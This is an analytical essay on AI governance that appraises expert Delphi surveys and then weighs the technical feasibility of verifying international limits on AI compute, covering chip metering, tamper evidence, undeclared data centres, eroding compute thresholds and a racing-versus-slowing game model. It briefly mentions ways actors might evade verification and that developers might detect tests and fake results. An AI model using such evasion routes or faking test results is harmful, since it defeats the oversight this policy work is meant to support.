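*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical Delphi procedure. Panellists may first suggest issues in answer to open questions, and the researchers turn these issues into closed questions, such as how likely an event is on a five-point scale. Each panellist answers alone and gives reasons. Everyone then receives a summary of the group's answers and reasons next to their own answers, and the researchers ask the same questions again. They stop when the answers settle,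 when the panel agrees or after a fixed number of rounds, and two or three rounds are usually enough.

Suppose a panellist gives a treaty a 5% chance and then learns that the median answer was 30%. She can read why the others were more hopeful, and perhaps learn of a new way to detect secret training runs. If she keeps her figure, her reasons may persuade some of the others in the next round. Answers are anonymous, so panellists don't have to defer to the most eminent person or lose face by changing their minds.

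Khodyakov and colleagues warn that extra rounds in a Delphi study cause some panellists to drop out and may lead others to adopt the majority's answer just to finish. Agreement at the end is therefore better evidence if the researchers report which arguments changed people's minds.

A Policy Delphi aims instead to map disagreement. Murray Turoff proposed the method in 1970 for policy questions that have no single correct answer. The organisers deliberately recruit people who disagree, sometimes as many as 50, and ask them to rate policy options for importance, desirability and feasibility. The survey can succeed even if the panel ends as divided as it began, as long as readers learn what divides it.

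In both kinds of study, researchers choose panellists for their knowledge, so the percentages describe the panel and may not hold for the whole profession. The panels are also often small. On a panel of 24, one person changing their mind moves the result by about four percentage points.

### What to check in a survey

Khodyakov and colleagues provide a checklist of 16 questions for judging a Delphi study. Four concern its defining features: anonymity, repeated questions, feedback to the panel and a statistical summary of the answers. If a study lacks any of these, they recommend lowering its overall grade by at least one level on a four-level scale. Most of the other questions also apply to ordinary surveys.

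A reader should find out how many people the researchers invited, how many answered and where those people work. An expert who thinks AI regulation is pointless may well ignore a long questionnaire about it, in which case the survey will overstate support for regulation. Similarly, if enthusiasts drop out between rounds, the panel seems to grow more sceptical even though nobody has changed their mind.

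The wording of the questions needs the same scrutiny. "Should AI companies accept outside audits?" encourages respondents to say yes because it mentions no drawbacks. A question about feasibility should specify who would act, by when, and whether respondents should assume a serious attempt. Otherwise respondents make their own assumptions, and the average mixes answers to different questions.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement. Khodyakov and his RAND colleagues tested five common types of consensus measure and got results ranging from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. They therefore advise researchers to choose a measure before seeing the answers.

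### What a European panel wanted and what it expected

The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues described in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). In April 2024 they invited 203 experts. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, so the panel had 29 members. Most were academics, think-tank and NGO staff, or EU policymakers. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

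In the first round, the panellists rated statements about the future for both probability and desirability. One statement was that treaties or international bodies would provide "robust instruments of global AI governance" by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86% called this desirable, but only 27% (six of 22) called it likely.

Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a desirability-probability gap, meaning that experts rate the measures they most want as among the least likely to happen. Their average scores for six possible developments, on scales from 1 to 5, allow a closer look:

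| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
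| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |

The panel considered the two developments it most wanted less likely than the three it ranked next in desirability. But the least likely development, severe restrictions on large models, was also the one it wanted least, so the panellists did not simply regard good measures as hopeless. Only eight of them called global governance unlikely, while eight were neutral and six thought it likely.

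Part of the gap may come from the word "robust", which was left undefined in the statement on global governance. Nearly anyone who wants global governance wants it to be robust, but a robust version is harder to get than a modest one. A panellist who thought a robust treaty unlikely might have given much better odds to an agreement on incident reporting.

Question format matters too. Citizen participation scored 4.14 when the panellists rated its desirability on its own, but came last when they ranked five priorities for AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility lowered its ranking. Another explanation is that the panellists liked the idea but preferred the other four, which only a ranking could reveal.

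The panellists were asked how likely each development was, and Ojanen and colleagues treat the answers as a guide to feasibility. But panellists could have given a development a low score because they doubted anyone would attempt it, even if they thought an attempt would succeed.

The study's rule for consensus could also mislead a hasty reader. Ojanen and colleagues report a "high consensus" of 82% that severe restrictions on large models were "neutral to unlikely". That figure combines equal numbers of neutral and "unlikely" answers, so only about 41% of the panellists thought such restrictions unlikely.

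The study lacks one of the core features on RAND's checklist. Its second round had new questions and new participants, and people received only a general account of the first round, so nobody could revise an earlier answer. Ojanen and colleagues chose this design to collect as many perspectives as possible, which suits a Policy Delphi. But their percentages still reflect first answers, and nobody knows which answers people would have kept after hearing another participant's objection.

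### An American panel whose doubts grew

RAND's own study of AI governance followed in January and February 2025. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report how 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measure over three rounds. The measures were meant to reduce the likelihood of catastrophic harms such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for bioweapons and loss of human control.

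The panel was not very hopeful about any of the categories, and considered most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

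By the final round, the panellists doubted the feasibility of most categories more than they had at the start. They may have persuaded one another, which is the aim of a Delphi study. They may also have been reacting to the news, as Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Khodyakov and colleagues describe such an effect in an earlier study, in which the COVID-19 lockdowns influenced experts' ratings of opioid policies that involved remote medical care. Or the more hopeful panellists may have dropped out. Only persuasion would make the final answers a more reliable judgement of the measures themselves than the earlier ones.

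The word "promising" is also ambiguous. A measure can be unpromising because it would not reduce harm or because Congress will not pass it. The panel's low opinion of mandatory audits is therefore poor evidence that audits do not work.

Audits did much better in two other surveys. In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports that respondents on average agreed with every statement, and that 98% agreed that companies building artificial general intelligence should have third parties audit their models. But the survey did not cover whether anyone could make companies follow these practices.

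In a 2024 survey, 76 specialists judged 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Their fields ranged from AI safety to critical infrastructure and biological weapons. They considered many of the measures both effective and technically feasible. The three that stood out were risk assessments before a model's release, third-party audits before release, and the sharing of safety incident reports and security information.

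An expert could consistently give all three answers: companies should accept audits, auditors could carry them out, and Washington will not require them. For that expert, the obstacle is political, and better auditing tools alone would not remove it. The RAND panellists' rating is therefore not enough to show that audits are technically infeasible. The surveys don't prove that the panellists reasoned this way, however, because different people took part in each one.

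### Do the two panels disagree about voluntary measures?

In the European study's second round, 80% of the panel disagreed that EU policy "should continue to rely on industry self-regulation". One panellist wrote that competition makes self-regulation "wholly unsuitable", and complained that AI companies had promised the UK early access to their models for testing but had not provided it. The American panel had put voluntary standards near the top of its list. The two panels seem to conflict, for which there are four possible explanations.

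The largest difference is probably in the questions. The Americans compared 11 kinds of measure, and a measure can be among the best two and still be inadequate. The Europeans were asked what policy should rely on. An expert might think that voluntary standards are the best measure Washington can get and also that no government should depend on them. The European question was also rather muddled, because it counted conformity assessments as self-regulation even though the EU's AI Act makes them compulsory for some systems. The 80% may therefore not all have been rejecting the same thing.

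The two panels also had different alternatives to self-regulation in mind. EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, a week before the European study's second round opened. For those panellists, relying on self-regulation could mean neglecting a law they already had. The United States had no comparable federal law, so voluntary standards would add some oversight where there was little.

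The two panels also answered at different times, the Europeans between April and June 2024 and the Americans in early 2025, during the change of president. An American panel in mid-2024 might have been more hopeful about mandatory rules.

The samples also differ. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that their shortage of industry respondents may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation, but the shortage is unlikely to explain the whole result. The 80% who rejected self-regulation amount to about 16 people. If five more people from industry had taken part and all had supported self-regulation, 64% of the panel would still have rejected it.

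The panels hardly conflict about what is likely to happen. Ojanen and colleagues write that their panel preferred enforceable rules but saw voluntary measures as more probable "given political realities". This is weaker evidence than the 80%, because none of the probability questions concerned voluntary measures, but it fits the Americans' view. The Europeans also did not object to standards as such. When they rated forums for global cooperation on AI, they put technical standards bodies first, narrowly ahead of international agreements. They did think resources for enforcement mattered more than standards for keeping the AI Act effective.

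The remaining disagreement is about whether binding rules are desirable. The Europeans clearly wanted them, while the Americans were uncertain about both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories. A hostile Congress explains doubts about feasibility, but it does not obviously make a good rule less desirable. One possible explanation is that people judge a rule partly by who would enforce it, and the two panels may have had different confidence in their governments. To test this, researchers would have to ask both panels the same questions and have them assume a competent enforcer.

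### Thresholds and the world in 2035

Some surveys are more useful for the details of a proposal than for its overall prospects. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about the levels of compute, capability or risk at which a developer should have to take additional measures. Of the 379 people invited, mostly from an OECD network of AI policy experts, 166 took part in September and October 2024. The questionnaire contained 98 statements. About 160 people answered the first questions and about 113 the last, so the later results leave out participants who stopped early.

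The respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They disagreed about compute thresholds. Some liked them because compute is easy to measure and check, while others thought companies could game them and that they would quickly become outdated. Even so, respondents widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

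The bills in Utah and Congress use compute thresholds to decide which developers have duties, not which models are unacceptably dangerous. The surveyed experts did not reject that use of compute, so a critic who cites their objection against the bills would be misapplying it. However, the fear that a compute threshold will become outdated does apply to the bills.

The respondents also said that thresholds based on risk or capability face obstacles because companies have a reason to underestimate their risks, methods for estimating risk are unreliable, and tests of models have serious limits. So an expert can want a threshold that outsiders can verify but doubt that today's tests are good enough for that.

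The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts more broadly about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal summarise the answers in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI development.

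Ojanen and colleagues had found much the same in Europe, where 81% thought AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, so two quite different groups share this pessimism. But keeping pace with AI is a demanding standard, since a country could pass a good audit law, enforce it and still fall behind. Neither result shows how likely a particular measure is to be adopted or to work.

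CFR's respondents considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. They were comparing it with other routes, and Brandt and Segal themselves call such an agreement a "dim prospect". More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, an accident could quickly make earlier ratings of political feasibility outdated.

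### Objections to asking experts, and some replies

The most direct criticism of these surveys is that their framing produces the answers. Schuett and colleagues concede that their 98 statements about how to design thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are a suitable tool, which they never asked about outright. The GovAI survey has a similar weakness because its respondents could endorse all 50 practices without giving anything up, whereas a company has to choose how to allocate its money and staff.

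However, such a bias would raise agreement with every statement, so it cannot easily explain why some statements got more support than others. The people who agreed that thresholds should be verifiable split over the role of compute in the same survey, after reading the same introduction. Readers can therefore trust the difference in support between two statements more than the level of support for either.

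In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking AI researchers for predictions at all. They criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They think such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the AI researchers who answered, 3% named existential risk, 11% malicious use and 10% misuse.

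The framing of their own question matters too, because someone who fears extinction but is slightly more worried about AI-assisted crime would not count among the 3%. Asking about each risk separately gives a different picture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, covered 24 kinds of risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, on current trends, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Both results can be right, because "catastrophic" need not mean existential. The 3% figure also reflects which worry comes first, while the Delphi study reports how likely experts think each harm is.

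O'Donovan and colleagues' sample is large, but it is not obviously more representative than those of the small governance surveys. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. The governance surveys had higher response rates, but their invitees were hand-picked.

The objection about privileged knowledge is stronger for feasibility than for technical risk, because knowing how to train a language model does not help anyone predict a Senate vote. Even specialists in politics are often poor forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, made more accurate predictions than the experts did.

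So a reader should give these panels' political forecasts only modest weight, and look at the reasons behind them. The European panellist who rejected self-regulation did so on the grounds that companies had not given the UK early access. Others can check that claim, and if it is true, it counts against relying on voluntary promises however many panellists made it. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse such comments together with the scores. The comments may be more useful than the scores for judging a proposal, because they show which obstacle each expert had in mind.

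## Checking claims that a measure cannot be built or verified

When an expert says that nobody could verify a limit on AI, others can test the claim without counting how many experts share it. They can list the tools that verification would require, find out how close each one is to working, and ask whom it has to work against and by when. A tool that can catch a careless company may be useless against a government that is trying to cheat. The date matters because a tool that won't be ready until 2033 can't be used when a treaty starts in 2028.

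### Twenty tools and how ready they are

Samar Ansari, of the University of Chester's school of computing and engineering, noticed that policy writers often refer to "on-chip metering" or "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) provides a starting list by sorting the proposals published between 2022 and 2026 into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use compute, six let outsiders verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules.

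Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs), the nine levels engineers use to describe how far a technology has come from an idea to a proven system.

| Rating | TRL | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Physical inspection of data centres |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute |
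| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear path to a product | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed off |

The ratings are one person's reading of public documents, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret. Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Still, the scale makes a vague objection more precise, because a critic who says that the technology "doesn't exist" has to say whether it needs two years of engineering or a scientific breakthrough.

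### Billing records, power meters and on-chip meters

Cloud providers already record which chips a customer rented, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. A regulator could use these billing records to estimate the size of a training run, so Ansari rates them as currently deployable. But the records don't cover companies that own their data centres, and a customer can divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only its own customers. Ansari recommends the records for domestic regulation and voluntary schemes. Under a treaty, inspectors would rely on records from companies that answer to the government being inspected.

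Power monitoring can help detect large training runs because they draw a lot of electricity at a steady rate. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Utilities already meter large buildings, so Ansari rates power monitoring as currently deployable for finding big computing sites. Distinguishing AI workloads from climate simulations or financial modelling is only a near-term prospect, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

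Even accurate detection software can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals has reached 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Suppose inspectors use such software on 1,000 data centres, 10 of which are secretly training models, and it is right 95% of the time about both those 10 and the other 990. It will flag nine or ten of the sites that are training models and about 50 that are not, so only about one alarm in six will be real. That is accurate enough for deciding which sites to inspect, but far too unreliable for imposing sanctions.

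On-chip metering would have each AI chip count its own operations and report them, or stop at a limit. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks, spread across the chip, each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip fails until someone authorises more.
- A separate processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, watches everything that goes in and out.
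- Software reads the performance counters that Nvidia's H100 already contains. This is the cheapest design, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest against an adversary.

An H100 has enough room for on-chip metering hardware. A security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion. But nobody has built a working prototype or shown that one would survive an owner determined to defeat it, so Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D. The claim that it is infeasible is therefore a strong objection to a law that takes effect in 2027 but a weak one to a treaty planned for 2036.

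### Do treaties have to wait for better chips?

Ansari's main finding is that the tools most needed for treaties are the least mature. A national regulator can order companies to hand over records, but rival governments want evidence that does not depend on each other's word, so they would want on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and off-switches built into the hardware. All of these require research and development.

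Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take about 4 more years to become widespread. If work began when the paper came out in April 2026, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can impose a chip design only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this leverage could fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and by 2036 on an optimistic one. On the pessimistic view, the chips would be widespread in time only if development went quickly.

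However, the finding is narrower than it sounds, because Ansari's list of core treaty tools also includes physical inspections and controls on the chip supply chain, which governments can use now. Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around such measures. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and on-chip mechanisms would come later, so that states could allow more uses with fewer inspections. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect today. If they are right, immature on-chip mechanisms make a treaty more expensive and intrusive but do not prevent it.

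Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if nobody can tell what a data centre is computing, the operator can switch it off and inspectors can check that it stays off. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a rule that permits some uses of the same chips and forbids others. A shutdown also gives up everything useful the chips were doing, but objecting to that loss is different from claiming that the measure can't be verified.

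### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Sceptics often argue that a government with good laboratories could defeat any device in its possession. That would rule out a tamper-proof device, which nobody can interfere with successfully, but a tamper-evident device only has to show that someone has interfered with it. For example, an inspector who finds a broken paper seal on a door knows that someone went in, even though the seal could not have stopped them.

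The standard a treaty needs depends on the adversary, and Ansari distinguishes three. Companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly attack the software, and existing security features can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some of the hardware. Against both, safeguards only have to make cheating cost more than complying. A state could take individual chips apart, but could hardly do so with thousands of them. Ansari worries more that a state would tamper with a chip's design before the factory produces it, which would compromise every chip made from that design.

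For states, Ansari recommends tamper evidence, the standard used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot remotely disable a reactor and relies on detecting what has happened. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for lessons about AI.

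Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone finds it in time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would progress faster the later it started. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival if it resumed at the start of the pause, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. Inspections every six months would at first leave at least six months to respond, but after two years the trailing country could catch up between two visits.

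Gan also calculates how long both countries would find the agreement worth its monitoring costs, which is 18.9 months in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the first day. The exact figures mean little, because Gan assumes the payoffs and takes the speed of AI progress from a scenario. But the example shows that a tool that is adequate when a treaty begins can become inadequate later, without anybody finding a new way to defeat it.

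### The case that verification can work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

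Their scheme addresses a basic conflict. A government can prove that it is complying by showing everything its computers do, but that would expose its secrets. The proposed solution has four steps:

1. The two sides inspect a data centre's hardware together and install sensors that reveal tampering without revealing the computations.
2. As the data centre works, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what the data was without disclosing it.
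3. The inspected country later brings the actual data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments, so nobody can substitute a cleaner version.
4. The neutral data centre runs the agreed tests and reports only the results.

The commitments can come from security features on the newest AI chips or from new devices in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy the network devices in as little as several months, because making them doesn't require the most advanced factories. They admit that many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network version remain open. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, has since repeated the argument that states and firms need not expose their secrets.

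They plan for a world in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spies use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover. Because they already allow for training spread over many sites, a critic who raises that objection has to show that their solution fails.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify the whole agreement, so anyone cheating would have to get past all of them.

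Suppose three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If one corrupt official could disable all three, the chance might be no better than 50%. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and much of their case depends on that independence.

They also acknowledge that the technical layers will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. They add that states could set up the layers that rely on people much sooner, but nobody knows how well those layers would work, because that depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are.

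### Where the authors differ

| | Adversary | Standard of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Companies, non-state groups and states, each with different abilities | Tampering by a state should leave evidence | About 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip tools |
| Harack and colleagues | States with secrets to protect | For negotiators to choose | About five years of serious effort, though some devices might take months |
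| Baker and colleagues | States determined to hide violations | Several layers that back one another up | No date, because it depends on R&D |

The experts agree on more than their conclusions suggest. None of them thinks that today's technology can reliably show what a rival's data centres are computing, and none requires perfect proof. Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. If a foolproof system covered only 80% of a country's hardware, they say, the importance of the gap would depend on the agreement's purpose. The missing 20% might be tolerable in a treaty meant to delay frontier AI development by a year, but not in one meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

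The disagreement is mainly about timing, and much of it comes from the choice of tool. About half or more of Ansari's timeline is the wait for new chips to replace old ones. Devices added to existing data centres, such as network taps, would avoid that wait. Ansari rates a similar device, a processor sealed in with the chip, as requiring R&D, but does not rate network taps separately. The Oxford timetable is plausible if taps work, but Ansari's is the better guide if only new chips will work.

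An experiment could settle one narrower disagreement. Harack and colleagues see a chance of a rapid rollout because leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. Ansari replies that current versions do not work across many chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. A chipmaker could demonstrate the feature on a large cluster and invite outsiders to attack it. Success would remove one reason to doubt that a treaty is verifiable, though it would not prove that it is.

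The optimistic reports are not fully independent confirmations, because the field is small. Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford and the RAND reports, and Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford one.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

Monitoring a data centre requires knowing that it exists. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three problems: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. For each problem, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the scale below which the tools stop working.

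They expect inspectors to cope with the first two problems even as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. New chips are fairly easy to track because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the essential machines. Inspectors would first lose the ability to find undeclared chips, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and leave fewer records.

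The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies should do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten still count hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known owner.

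Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid groups of more than 16 chips outside monitored sites. To find groups between those two sizes, inspectors would depend mainly on declarations, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's, and found that they focus more on controlling monitored chips than on finding the rest.

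This is probably the best technical objection to a strict treaty. But if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the only undeclared chips are those sold before the treaty began, and they matter less as they age. The objection is also much weaker against a treaty that covers only the largest training runs.

### How long a fixed compute threshold lasts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Better algorithms would erode this limit just as they would MIRI's. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take, after t years,

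C(t) = 10^25 / g^t.

The requirement falls to 10^24 when g^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log g. This takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and about 1.3 years if it rises sixfold each year. A developer could then build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute threshold set in the law, and the law's duties would not apply.

Ansari adds that training compute was never a complete measure of danger. Developers can also make a model more capable by fine-tuning it, training it on a larger model's output or giving it more computing time to answer. Regulators also have no independent way to check how much compute developers use. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report it.

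The usual reply is that regulators can revise the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular meetings of an expert panel. The panel would run broad tests of capability and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. The paper notes that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

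How well this works depends on how quickly the panel acts. If it revises the threshold once a year, the threshold is at worst three times too high at the slower rate of progress and six times too high at the faster one. Regulators could allow for an error of that size by setting the threshold lower initially. If a revision takes two years, the threshold could be 9 or 36 times too high. An automatic formula would be faster but could use the wrong rate. If it used a threefold gain each year and the real gain was sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years.

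The panel would also always be somewhat late, because it can detect a gain in efficiency only by testing a more efficient model that somebody has already trained. If the developer has published that model, nobody can recall it.

The reply omits that lowering the threshold makes it harder to enforce. With the same type of chip and the same training time, a run that needs a tenth of the compute needs a tenth of the chips. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today, enough to be detected by satellite, would need 1,000 in about two years. Each time regulators lower the threshold, they have more companies to supervise and smaller sites to find, until they reach the breaking point that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

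Baker and colleagues agree that it is probably not viable to prevent violations indefinitely when they take only a fixed amount of compute. They think verification should cover the most capable models long enough for people to understand the new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by limiting chip production, though this would have serious downsides.

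The erosion of thresholds is therefore a serious objection to a permanent limit on compute alone. It is a much weaker objection to the year or two of delay that Amodei hopes for, because a competent panel could probably keep up for that long. MIRI's limits on research would slow the erosion, but they would also have to be verified. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores possible methods and warns that publishing them could help people evade the rules.

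Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold meant to cover only the leading developers would have to rise tenfold every 1.7 years, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability would have to fall. Anyone who calls a threshold outdated should therefore say whether it now covers too few models or too many.

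### Rules triggered by what a model can do

Legislators could avoid the problem by writing the rule in terms of capability. They could use, for instance, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agreement might require developers to stop when a model reaches a horizon of, say, 40 hours.

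At present, nobody could reliably tell when that had happened. In May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then it had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's tests could show that such a model was near or beyond the limit of what they measure, but they could not settle a dispute between a developer who reported 25 hours and a rival who claimed the true figure was 50.

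Negotiators could instead set the trigger at 16 hours, where the measurement still works. But at least one model has already reached that level, so the rule would take effect immediately. Some people want that, but it is a different proposal from a limit that would apply only if models became more capable. METR could also add longer tasks, but that takes time because someone has to establish how long skilled people need for them, and a 160-hour task takes a person about a month.

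The gap in METR's measurements may be temporary. Al Ramiah and colleagues raise a more lasting objection to capability triggers: tests find only the dangers somebody thought to test for. They therefore prefer to use compute as the trigger and tests only to adjust it. Baker and colleagues add that dishonest developers might recognise when someone is testing their product and fake the results.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. This was hard, but the two carried different warheads, so inspectors had a physical difference to look for. No comparable method exists for detecting in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a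 strong objection to rules that depend on whether a model is dangerous, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which inspectors can count, or on electricity, which they can measure.

An agreement that uses capability tests should specify what happens when a result is unclear. For ambiguous signs of a violation, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the computers concerned, and partial penalties. The parties could apply the same steps when a model's score is beyond what the test can measure. They would have to agree on this beforehand, because a developer whose model has just reached that point has a strong incentive to argue that an unreliable score should not count.

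## Checking claims that governments and companies will not act

Even a treaty that inspectors could verify needs governments willing to sign it. Critics of slowing AI often claim there are none, predicting that Trump would refuse, Beijing would cheat, and no company would hold back while its rivals carried on. Four kinds of evidence help check these predictions about how particular people will behave: what each party gains by refusing, how similar disputes ended, what the public wants, and how earlier predictions turned out.

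### A game of slowing and racing

Suppose two players, say the United States and China, each choose whether to slow AI development or race, without knowing what the other will choose. If both slow, each gets 3 points. If only one races, the racer gets 4 for taking the lead and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. If either races, there is also a chance r of a catastrophe in which each loses L points, so each loses rL on average.

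| Your payoff | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 3 | 0 − rL |
| You race | 4 − rL | 2 − rL |

If your rival races, racing is better by 2 points however great the danger, because you face the same expected loss whether or not you race. If your rival slows, racing is better only if 4 − rL is more than 3, that is, if rL is less than 1.

When rL is below 1, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 − rL, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow does little to help, since either player would gain by breaking it.

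When rL is above 1, the players are in an assurance game, where each does better if both slow than if it races alone. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, because in either case neither player gains by switching alone. A treaty could therefore last once it existed, but reaching one would be difficult.

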